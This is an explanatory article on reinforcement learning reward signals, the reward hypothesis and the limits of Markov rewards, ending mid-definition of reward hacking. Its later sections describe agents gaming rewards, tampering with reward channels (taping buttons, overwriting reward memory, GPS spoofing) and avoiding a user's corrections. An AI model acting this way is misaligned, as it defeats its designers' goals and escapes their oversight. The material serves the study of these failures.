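# Reward signals as a substitute for goals in reinforcement learning, and why the substitution fails for highly capable agents

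## How reinforcement learning works and where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical grade for the result, called the reward signal, and adjusts itself so that higher grades become more likely. The supervisor is the person, piece of code or other model that decides how large the reward should be. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs and robots, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models.

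Reinforcement learning is appealing largely because the supervisor has to supply so little. Supervised learning, the other main way to train a network for a task, requires examples of the correct answer. A reward only grades what the agent did, so people can train an agent to do things they cannot do themselves. The supervisor also doesn't have to specify, in terms a machine can use, what state of the world would count as success.

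*Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, gives a simple example. Someone wants a machine to put one apricot on a plate. The machine sees the room through a video camera. A human observer watches the plate and presses a button when they see an apricot on it, and the button press is the machine's reward. The person has an environmental goal, which is a goal about the state of the world (here, what is on the plate) rather than about what the agent observes.

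### The loop of action, observation and reward

The agent and the world interact in steps. At step t the agent takes an action, Aₜ. The world changes, partly because of the action and partly from other causes, and the agent then receives an observation, Oₜ₊₁, and a reward, Rₜ₊₁. If the apricot machine is a robot arm, an action might be a set of motor voltages. The observation is the next camera frame, and the reward is 1 if the observer pressed the button during that step and 0 if not. An observation usually contains only part of the world's state. The camera doesn't show what is behind the fruit bowl, so an agent that needs to know has to infer it from earlier frames.

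The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action, given what it has observed so far. It is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action, and training changes the numbers inside that network.

A single reward is a poor guide for training a policy, because a good move may pay off only much later. The usual target is therefore the return, a sum of all the rewards still to come in which later ones count for less:

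Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards keep nearly their full weight. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each trial ends with the first press of the button, which earns a reward of 1. Pressing it on the fifth step gives a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, while pressing it on the twentieth gives 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, so maximizing return favors pressing the button sooner. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10.

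The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards if it keeps to its policy. Value can differ widely from reward. While the arm holds an apricot just above the plate, the reward is still 0 because nobody has pressed anything, but the value is close to 1. The agent receives rewards directly but has to estimate values from long experience. The return at one step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after, and one common method uses this relationship to estimate values. After each move, the algorithm shifts its estimate for the previous state slightly towards the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the new state. Over many trials, higher estimates spread backwards from holding the apricot over the plate, to grasping it, to reaching for it.

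Some agents also have a world model, a component that predicts what will happen and what reward will follow if the agent takes a given action.

### Model-free and model-based learning

Model-free methods let an agent learn without a world model. They adjust the policy, or a store of estimated values, directly from the rewards that followed past actions. Model-based methods use experience to improve the world model, then search for a plan with a high predicted return.

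A maze with two successive junctions shows the difference between model-free and model-based learning. Turning left and then right leads to a box with a reward of 4, left and left to 0, right and left to 2, and right and right to 3. A model-free learner that has run the maze many times stores one number for each turn at each junction. It goes left, then right, because those turns have the highest numbers, but it has no record of where each box is. A model-based learner stores a map of the maze and a list of what each box contains, and it finds the same route by comparing the four paths.

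Now suppose someone reduces the reward in the best box from 4 to 1 and shows both learners the change without letting them run the maze. The model-based learner updates one entry in its list, compares the paths again, and turns right twice for a reward of 3, even though it has never received the lower reward on the old route. The model-free learner keeps turning left until it has reached the changed box, perhaps many times, and its stored values have fallen enough to change its route.

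Psychologists make a similar distinction in animals between habit and goal-directed behaviour. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then took the lever away, gave the rats free pellets, and injected some of them with a drug that caused nausea. When the lever was returned, disconnected from the dispenser, the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although pressing had never been followed by sickness. The usual explanation is that they combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets bring nausea. Adams later found that injected rats trained with 500 rewarded presses instead of 100 kept pressing almost as much as uninjected rats.

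A model-free learner, then, can come to favour only actions it has tried or ones its network treats as similar, whereas a model-based learner can choose a plan it has never carried out, purely because the model predicts a high reward. To predict reward well, the model has to cover whatever the reward depends on, which in the apricot case includes the observer and the button.

The algorithms that train language models are mostly model-free. A widely used one, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several responses to the same prompt, compares their rewards, and makes the better-than-average responses more probable. It does not predict the reward of a plan. "Model-free" describes only the training algorithm, but the network being trained has already learned from a large body of text to predict much about the world, and it can reason about consequences before it answers.

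### Where the reward comes from

The world at large does not provide numerical rewards. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) argues that in every case he knows of, they come from people, directly or indirectly. The environment can seem to provide the reward in a board game because the rules determine who won.

The most direct source of reward is a person who watches the agent and gives reward by hand. TAMER, a 2009 method that Mathewson cites, let human trainers shape an agent's behaviour in this way. It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but would struggle to write a rule for it. However, people are slow, and they disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgements. An agent may also need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*), and no person can grade every step of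 that.

A second route is to write the judgement down in advance as a reward function, a rule that turns states, actions or observations into reward. The Go program AlphaGo received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move. Even this required choosing a precise way to score a finished board, because human rule sets differ in rare cases. OpenAI's system for the team game Dota 2 used a far more elaborate function, a weighted sum of many signals from the game, and expert players helped to choose the weights. When the team rewarded only wins and losses, training took about ten times as long. Sony's racing agent for Gran Turismo received reward for speed around the track and penalties for leaving it or hitting a wall, and the developers revised the function repeatedly as they watched the agent drive.

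The third route uses a network trained to predict human judgments. In the scheme Leike and colleagues set out, a user gives feedback on samples of the agent's behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict that feedback and supplies the reward for the agent's training. The reward model and the agent learn at the same time, so the user can keep correcting the reward model as the agent's behaviour changes. For language models, the feedback is often a choice between two responses. The reward model is usually fitted so that the first response's score minus the second's gives the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. The user only has to judge outcomes, and the algorithm works out which actions led to them. The scheme explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

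Developers do not need a reward model when a program can check the answer to a task. Unit tests check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones, and a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in which a response received one reward for following the required format and another for a correct answer. An automated process that scores a language model's outputs in training or testing is called a grader.

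Such checks need a clear right answer, as *RubricHub* (2026) notes, and much of what people ask of a language model has none. For open-ended tasks, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a second language model uses to judge the response. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reward is calculated. Each criterion has a weight, positive for things the response should do and negative for things it should avoid. The judge returns 1 for each criterion the response meets and 0 for each it doesn't, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 for advising emergency care, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −4 for stating a diagnosis as certain. A response that advises emergency care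 but doesn't ask about duration and states a diagnosis as certain gets (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. A response that does both of the desired things and doesn't state a diagnosis as certain gets 1.

Language models in 2026 learn from a mixture of these sources, though direct button-pressing is little used at this scale. Plesner and colleagues describe automatically checkable rewards as the preferred method for training models to reason, with rubrics extending the approach to medicine, law and finance. Human preferences are also still used. A version of DeepSeek-R1 trained only on rule-based rewards tended to mix languages in its answers, so its developers added later stages with example responses and preferences to improve the prose. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the jobs given to crowd workers, but its account of training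 does not break down the mix of rewards.

Models are doing more and more of the judging. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its model to judge outputs as well as write them, using only a small set of human annotations. Price is one attraction. In the medical experiments of Plesner and colleagues, a small open model graded a thousand responses for about 45 cents, compared with $133 for a leading commercial model that graded more carefully, one criterion at a time. Policies trained on the small model's grades scored on average within about one point out of 100 of the best policies in the study. The study didn't train any policies on the expensive model's grades, so it doesn't show how much better they would have been.

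### The links of the reward channel

Textbook diagrams show the reward as a single arrow from the environment to the agent. Behind the arrow is the reward channel, the whole physical and computational route by which the supervisor's judgement becomes the number that the agent receives. In the apricot case the route from the plate to the learner has seven links:

1. An apricot lies on the plate.
2. Light from the plate reaches the observer's eyes and produces an impression of a small orange fruit.
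3. The observer judges that the fruit is an apricot and that it is on the plate.
4. The observer presses the button.
5. The press closes a circuit, and a voltage reaches a computer.
6. Software reads the voltage and converts it into a number, 1 for a press and 0 for none.
7. The software stores the number in the learner's memory, beside the action and the camera frame from the same step.

The learning algorithm reads only the stored number. The person who set up the experiment cares about the first link.

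By convention, an agent's environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will. The mechanism that computes the reward is therefore part of the environment, even when it is inside the same robot as the agent. This boundary marks only the limit of the agent's direct control, so the agent may still know in detail how its reward is computed.

A language model's reward channel has fewer physical parts but the same general shape. For a coding task, the first link is whether the program does what the user needs. Tests then run the program on a handful of inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, which replaces the observer's judgement, and a script turns the result into a number for the training software. With a rubric, the judgement also passes through language, and Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, stress that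 the wording and layout of the criteria can affect the score. Plesner and colleagues distinguish the verdict from the fact by defining an "oracle" verifier that would always return the true verdict. They call it unattainable and treat both human annotators and model judges as approximations to it.

Arbital begins with the case in which the observer sees correctly, judges correctly and presses faithfully, and the wiring works. Let E₁ be 1 if an apricot is on the plate and 0 if not, and let R be the reward. In this case R equals E₁ at every step, so learning to make the reward 1 coincides with learning to put an apricot on the plate. A model-free arm moves at random until an apricot happens to land on the plate, and training then makes the movements that led to the press more likely. A model-based arm learns how its motors move fruit and what tends to come before a press, then searches for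 a short plan that ends in one. For both arms, the policy with the highest return gets a real apricot onto the plate in the fewest steps.

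## What a reward signal can say about a goal

Recognising a good outcome is often easier than defining one. The observer who watches the plate never has to define an apricot. A definition that a program could apply to camera frames would have to deal with nectarines, dried fruit and half-eaten apricots, but the observer settles such cases by looking. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) points out that human feedback can turn even an "I'll know it when I see it" goal into something an agent can pursue.

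Recognition alone is not quite enough, because a reward is an amount. The supervisor of a household robot has to decide how many dropped forks are as bad as one scuffed wall. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites this difficulty and divides the supervisor's work into two questions, which are what task the supervisor has in mind and what signal will lead the agent to do it. The paper treats reward as an answer to the second question only, and for some tasks there may be no reward that answers it.

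### The interaction problem and AIXI

The purest version of the idea has no plate or observer, only the signal. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter posed it in 2000, and Soares (2015) calls it the interaction problem in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. An agent and an environment take turns, and each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can be any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) that computes the next observation from the actions so far, as long as the rewards it gives never total more than 1. The agent is any rule for choosing the next action from the observations so far.

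In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned this problem into a measure of intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent A is

LH(A) = Σ 2^(−⟨M⟩) · R(M, A), summed over all permitted environments M.

R(M, A) is the total reward that agent A collects in environment M. It needs no discount rate, because the total can't exceed 1. ⟨M⟩ is the number of bits needed to specify M to a fixed reference computer, and each extra bit halves an environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 13-bit one has a weight of 1/8,192. An agent that collects 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second adds about 0.0009 to its score, nearly all of it from the simpler environment. The sum runs over every environment so that an agent can't score well by having the right moves for one of them built in. Simpler environments get more weight, a form of Occam's razor, because there are exponentially more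 long programs than short ones, so any particular long one has to count for less.

AIXI is Hutter's idealised solution. It begins with every possible environment program, weighted by simplicity, and discards those that are inconsistent with its observations. It then calculates the expected reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon, using the remaining programs, and takes the first action of the best sequence. No computer can run AIXI exactly, though researchers have built computable approximations. The horizon also causes odd behaviour. Soares imagines a button that reduces reward by 1 when pressed, adds 10 at the horizon and subtracts 100 one step later. AIXI keeps pressing it because the loss of 100 always falls one step beyond the horizon.

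The interaction problem assumes that the environment reacts only to the agent's actions, and Soares gives an example that breaks this assumption. A box holds ten prizes and normally gives out one. An agent can crack it open and take all ten, but only by doing a very long computation, and the box destroys itself if the agent gives off too much heat. The reward then depends on the agent's hardware, and no environment in the sum can represent that.

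The formula doesn't refer to any goal outside the reward signal. A total reward of 0.9 counts the same however the agent obtained it, so Soares argues that the highest scorers would be agents good at taking over their own input channels. Hutter's problem fully describes getting reward, but it describes achieving goals only to the extent that a reward can represent a goal.

### The reward hypothesis and "Reward is enough"

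The most ambitious claim about what rewards can express is the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) connects this to the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The paper points out that if Sutton and McCarthy are both right, solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI.

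The best argument for the reward hypothesis comes from decision theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among gambles obey four conditions, a utility function exists whose expected value ranks the gambles in the same order. The outcomes of these gambles can be histories, meaning complete records of what an agent observed and did. If the empty history has a utility of 0 and the reward at each step is the change in the history's utility, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Any goal that obeys the four conditions can therefore be expressed as a reward. However, Bowling and colleagues note that this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, so a supervisor or agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

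"Reward is enough" is a different hypothesis, as Silver and colleagues say in a footnote, and it is about abilities. They propose that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities can all arise because an agent in a rich environment needs them to maximise some reward. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness has to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things go, and persuade children to make less mess. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, which received reward only for the result of a game of Go and learned openings, tactics and endgames that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. They acknowledge that environments like Go are far narrower than the natural world.

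"Reward is Enough" suggests that intelligence depends little on which reward the designer picks. An agent given a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might learn about tides, invent quarrying tools and found a pebble-collecting company. This makes the paper's hypothesis more plausible as an account of intelligence, but it doesn't help a designer choose a reward. If rewards for collecting pebbles and for cleaning kitchens can both produce a capable agent, then an agent's capability isn't evidence that its reward matched what anyone wanted.

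TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that it offers assertion in place of evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, sees it as a revival of radical behaviourism and of *Homo economicus*, the self-interested calculator of economic theory. Silver and colleagues had partly anticipated this criticism, writing that reinforcement learning, unlike behaviourism, lets an agent build and use internal state. The charge of vagueness is harder to answer, since almost any ability can be described after the fact as serving some reward. Language models don't settle the matter, because they acquire much of their ability by predicting text before they receive any reward.

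In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander questions whether the human world is literally a reinforcement learning environment. He asks whether the punishment for touching a hot stove arrives on contact, when the nerve signal reaches the brain, or after the brain has interpreted it. Reinforcement learning theory treats reward as a number the agent receives, but it is hard to say at what point a person receives it.

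Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that agents maximise reward but deny that a single number is enough. Silver and colleagues had suggested that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. But a weighted sum can never select certain compromises. Suppose a taxi can take three routes. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and the third scores 4 for both. With any weights that sum to 1, one of the extreme routes gets at least 5 and the compromise gets 4. A passenger who wants the worse of the two scores to be as high as possible would choose the compromise. A supervisor who sees the whole trip could still use one number, by giving the lower score as the reward. A single number becomes a problem when speed and comfort build up over many steps and the supervisor has to reward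 each step separately.

Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent with separate signals can adapt quickly when priorities change, and that relying on a single number raises the risk of unsafe behaviour. They also argue from biology that one signal could not combine pain, which calls for an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours. But *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which is also critical of the reward hypothesis, concedes that having many drives does not refute it, because a fixed formula can merge them into one number and the state can include whatever changes their relative weight. The paper sees a different difficulty, which is that a drive sets a minimum to be met rather than a quantity to be maximised.

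### A goal that no step-by-step reward expresses

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and the action taken in it. A small example shows that some simple goals cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

A robot arm lays forks at a table with two seats, X and Y. At each step a coin toss decides which seat comes next, whatever the arm has done, so over time it visits both equally often. It can put the fork on the left (L) or the right (R). The host doesn't mind which side the arm uses, as long as it uses the same side at both seats. There are four fixed policies, and the host wants exactly two of them, LL and RR, to be optimal. (The first letter is the side at X and the second the side at Y.)

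Let r(X, L) be the reward for putting the fork on the left at seat X, and so on. The arm is at each seat half the time, so the expected return of a policy is the sum of its two rewards multiplied by a constant c, which equals 1/(2(1 − γ)):

J(LL) = c[r(X, L) + r(Y, L)]
J(RR) = c[r(X, R) + r(Y, R)]
J(LR) = c[r(X, L) + r(Y, R)]
J(RL) = c[r(X, R) + r(Y, L)]

Adding the first two lines gives c times the sum of all four rewards. Adding the last two gives the same thing, so

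J(LL) + J(RR) = J(LR) + J(RL).

Suppose LL and RR are both optimal, each with return V. The left side is then 2V, so the right side is also 2V. Neither LR nor RL can have a return above V, the maximum, so both must have a return of exactly V. Every reward that makes the two matching policies optimal therefore also makes the two mismatched ones optimal.

A numerical example shows how rewards fail to capture the goal. If a left-hand fork earns 1 at either seat, LL earns 2 (leaving out the constant). For RR to earn 2 as well, the two right-hand rewards must add up to 2. If they are 1 and 1, all four policies earn 2. If they are 2 at X and 0 at Y, RL earns 3 and beats both of the policies the host wanted. Letting LL and RR earn different amounts doesn't help. For each of them to beat both mismatched policies, LL and RR together would have to earn more than the mismatched policies together, but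 the two totals are always equal.

Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the agent should take different actions in the two states. They proved that the same kind of failure can occur whether a task is stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. To test how common it is, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that, given a complete description of the environment and the task, either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists.

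The host has several options. One is to reward only "always left", which is easy but rules out an acceptable option. Another is to let the reward depend on the fork already lying at the other seat and give 1 whenever the two match. This adds a little history to the state, which makes the goal expressible. A third is to use two signals. The first gives 1 for a right-hand fork at X and 1 for a left-hand fork at Y, and the second gives 1 for each of the opposite choices. LL and RR score 1 on each signal, while LR and RL score 2 on one and 0 on the other, so requiring at least 1 on both selects exactly the matching policies. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves more generally that, for any set of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards can pick it out.

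### What a goal must be like to have a reward

Bowling and colleagues asked which goals do have a Markov reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among gambles over histories. A goal has a Markov reward exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms, the first four of which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the supervisor prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who regards justice and mercy as impossible to compare fails this axiom.
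2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Preferences can't run in a circle.
3. Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identical coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
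4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is a fast, safe taxi ride, B a slow, safe one and C a crash. A company that would accept no added risk of a crash for any gain in speed has no such break-even point.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by some factor between 0 and 1. It can shrink the difference or remove it, but it can't enlarge or reverse it.

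The fifth axiom is the new one, and it does the work of making the reward Markov. Let u be the utility of a history, t a single step, and t·A the history A with t added in front. The axiom says that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

If B is the empty history, which has a utility of 0, and r(t) is the utility of step t alone, the equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). This is the same rule that links one step's return to the next, except that the discount rate may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues have had the theorem checked in Lean, a computer system for verifying proofs.

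The fork-laying goal breaks the fifth axiom. After a left-hand fork at X, the host prefers a left-hand fork at Y, so by the axiom a left-hand fork at Y must be better than a right-hand one when considered alone. After a right-hand fork at X, the host prefers a right-hand fork at Y, so by the axiom the opposite must also be true, which is a contradiction.

Other goals fail for similar reasons. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined three kinds, requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly rather than only put the right one on top. They justify this strict requirement by pointing out that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters.

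A single Markov reward can provably capture a task with several objectives only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of those objectives. This rules out giving one objective absolute priority over another, or maximising one while keeping another above a threshold, except in trivial cases.

The second kind of task involves aversion to risk. Someone might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this caution with a utility function in which each additional unit is worth less than the last. Skalse and Abate showed that, at ordinary discount rates, no Markov reward can represent such a function of the return across all possible histories. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already collected, and a Markov reward does not track that total.

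Their third kind concerns what an agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, a designer could list every state from which return is possible and penalise the others. No single reward function does this in all environments, because whether return is possible depends on how each environment works. Abel and colleagues found a related problem with more ordinary tasks: some have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. This matters because reinforcement learning is supposed to let an agent work in environments its designer doesn't fully understand.

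*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier workshop paper by Skalse and Abate, presented these results as a disproof. Bowling and colleagues set out what the hypothesis requires, without affirming or refuting it. In their account, constraints can violate the independence or continuity axiom, and at least some cases of risk aversion violate the fifth axiom but can be resolved by enlarging the state. They also answer the objection that people are irrational by distinguishing how people behave when pursuing a goal from whether the goal is coherent.

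The two groups disagree less about the mathematics than about what should count as a goal. A strict safety limit is surely a goal in the ordinary sense, and so is preserving the ability to go back. The hypothesis, taken literally, is therefore too strong for Markov rewards. This matters less in practice, because a supervisor can often get around these obstacles by enlarging the state, adding a signal or imposing a constraint. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and proposes replacing reward functions with explicit goals and constraints. But all these results concern whether a suitable reward function exists, and assume that someone can compute it correctly and send the result to the agent.

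### Reward as a definition and reward as evidence

A reward number has no meaning of its own in this setting. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a reward of "7" and argues that two utility functions mean the same thing if they put the options in the same order. Doubling every reward in the apricot example would not change which policy is best. The ordering could still relate to the supervisor's goal in two quite different ways.

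On one reading, reward defines the goal, so the reward cannot be incorrect. For the apricot machine, success means receiving 1s. The machine succeeds if the observer mistakes a wax apricot for a real one and presses the button, and it fails if the observer looks away and misses a real apricot.

On the other reading, the goal is an apricot on the plate and the reward is evidence about whether one is there. Suppose an apricot is as likely to be present as absent, and the observer presses the button in 95% of cases when one is present and in 2% when none is. A press then raises the probability of an apricot from 50% to about 98%. If someone tapes the button down, the machine receives a reward of 1 whether or not an apricot is there, so the reward carries no information about the plate and the probability stays at 50%.

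The two readings agree as long as the observer is reliable and the channel is intact, so it is easy to switch from one to the other without noticing. Silver and colleagues describe a reward as "an instantaneous measurement of progress towards a goal", which treats it as evidence, but their hypothesis is about agents that maximise the measurement. They make the same switch with their kitchen robot, whose goal is to maximise a signal that measures cleanliness. A footnote suggests that occasional human inspection could supply the measurement, but a kitchen can pass occasional inspection without being clean.

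*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises the distinction. A "true" reward function represents what the designer wants. The agent doesn't know this function, and it is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy that approximates it. The agent's objective contains only the proxy, so the agent does not treat it as an approximation, even if the designer describes it as one.

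Standard algorithms increase the return without considering what the rewards are evidence for. An agent that treated rewards as evidence would need some account of what they are about. Agents designed this way, called value learners, face the problem of locating things like apricots inside their own world models.

### Expressible goals that no available channel measures

The apricot goal meets every condition in the formal literature. A reward of 1 when an apricot is on the plate and 0 otherwise depends only on the current state, so it is a Markov reward and satisfies all five axioms. But its value depends on what is on the plate, and the observer has access only to the light coming from the plate.

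Suppose a real apricot and a wax one look identical to an observer. Any reward based only on what the observer sees must be the same for both, so it cannot rank the real apricot higher. The same holds for any two states of the world that give the observer the same observations. Better instruments can separate some of these pairs, but not all of them. For example, the observer could weigh the fruit or cut it open, though this would lengthen each trial or ruin the apricot.

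The theorem of Bowling and colleagues includes this limit. They give one version for the agent's own preferences and another for those of a designer, who may observe more than the agent does. In the designer's version, both the preferences and the reward are about histories of the designer's observations. The reward is about states of the world only in the special case where the designer observes those states directly. Expressing a goal about something the designer can't observe would require a signal the designer has no way to produce.

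A reward signal also can't depend on outcomes that occur after training ends. An engineering firm might want a model to design bridges that will still be standing in fifty years. The reward is easy to state, 1 if the bridge stands and 0 if it has collapsed, but training can't wait that long. The firm has to reward something available now, such as a simulation result or an engineer's opinion of the drawings. A rubric for medical advice involves a similar substitution. The goal is for the person with chest pain to recover, but the model that applies the rubric can grade only the text of the response.

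## The ways reward can come apart from the goal

The apricot machine does what its owner wants only as long as the easiest way to get the button pressed is to put an apricot on the plate. Arbital lists four ways a more capable machine could get the reward without providing the apricot, each of which breaks the reward channel at a different point.

The machine might make a fake, such as a wax apricot, that fools the observer. The error occurs in the observer's judgement, and every later step works as designed.

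The agent might take control of the button by reaching across to press it or by taping it down. The observer may see that the plate is empty, but their judgement no longer decides whether the circuit closes.

The agent might change what happens between the button and the sensor. For example, it could bridge the wires so that the voltage is always present, or edit the software to record a 1 without any voltage.

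The agent might also control the sensor's signal by writing 1s into the memory from which the learning algorithm reads its rewards. Nothing earlier in the channel would then affect the reward.

The fix depends on where the link between reward and goal fails. A more perceptive observer would catch the wax apricot but could do nothing about overwritten memory. According to Arbital, all four failures occur because the designers meant there to be only one effective way to produce the reward, but a machine with a wider range of actions has others.

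### Reward gaming and reward tampering

Reward gaming means earning reward through a flaw in the reward function while leaving the reward channel intact. In a well-known case from 2016, an agent trained on a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The game computed the score exactly as its programmers had written it. Learned reward models have such flaws too. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the game score fell sharply.

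It can be hard to tell reward gaming from ingenuity. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo surprised expert commentators with move 37, which turned out to be strong. Both this move and the boat's circling were unexpected ways to earn reward, but only AlphaGo's move served what its designers wanted, which was to win.

Reward tampering means earning reward by changing the channel that delivers it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines tampering with the reward function in terms of the designers' assumptions. Designers expect the function they implemented to match the one they intended as long as certain conditions hold, such as the agent leaving the function's code alone. The agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. In the paper's grid-based example,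 an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each 1 or −1, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond, and the agent can flip either one by standing on a particular tile. The designers want only diamonds, but the best policy for a standard agent is to set both numbers to 1 and collect both rocks and diamonds.

A bug in *Super Mario World* is a borderline case between gaming a reward and overwriting it. A player who performs a certain sequence of moves can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could use the bug to set its own score. It would be overwriting its reward, but only through legal controller presses. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual description of an environment, with its states and actions, is not enough to classify such cases. Someone also has to specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function.

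An agent can also tamper with the reward function's inputs instead of the function itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stops driving. They define input tampering as changing the relationship between the features that matter to the task and what the reward function observes, beyond the range the designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but this isn't tampering because designers expect it. Holding a picture in front of the camera is harder to classify, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. It counts as tampering under this definition because the image no longer depends on the features that matter to the task.

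The wax apricot could be classed as either gaming or input tampering. It is gaming if the flaw is the observer's rule of pressing for anything that looks like an apricot, and input tampering if the wax interferes with what the observer sees. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a type of gaming.

The last kind is tampering with the supervisor's feedback, which can occur when people train or correct the reward function while the agent works. In a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the function wrongly rewards rocks at first, and the user corrects it if the agent passes the user's tile. An agent that walks around the user keeps earning reward for rocks. This case is borderline because the agent hasn't altered anything, and it counts as tampering only because the designers assumed that the agent would not avoid the user. Everitt and colleagues class feedback tampering as a form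 of reward-function tampering, since it influences what the function becomes.

Gaming and tampering may need different remedies. Leike and colleagues argue that a more accurate reward model can in principle solve gaming, but that tampering may require stronger protection for the software, the hardware and the feedback.

### Conflicting uses of "reward hacking" and "wireheading"

Researchers don't use these terms consistently. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the designer's intent, such as a cleaning robot closing its eyes so that it sees no mess. Leike and colleagues also use it as the umbrella term and divide it into reward gaming and reward tampering. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first equates reward hacking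 with "specification gaming", a common name for reward gaming, but then lists specification gaming as one category of reward hacking, alongside reward tampering and wireheading.

The meaning of "wireheading" varies even more. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. Amodei and colleagues use it for an agent that tampers with the physical implementation of its reward. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, extend it to an agent that corrupts its reward signal, reward function, observations or beliefs. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) restricts it to rewriting the reward function's source code. A claim that a design "prevents wireheading" could therefore mean that it protects only that source code or that it protects the whole reward channel.

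### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when a proxy for the true reward function can mislead. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

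J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

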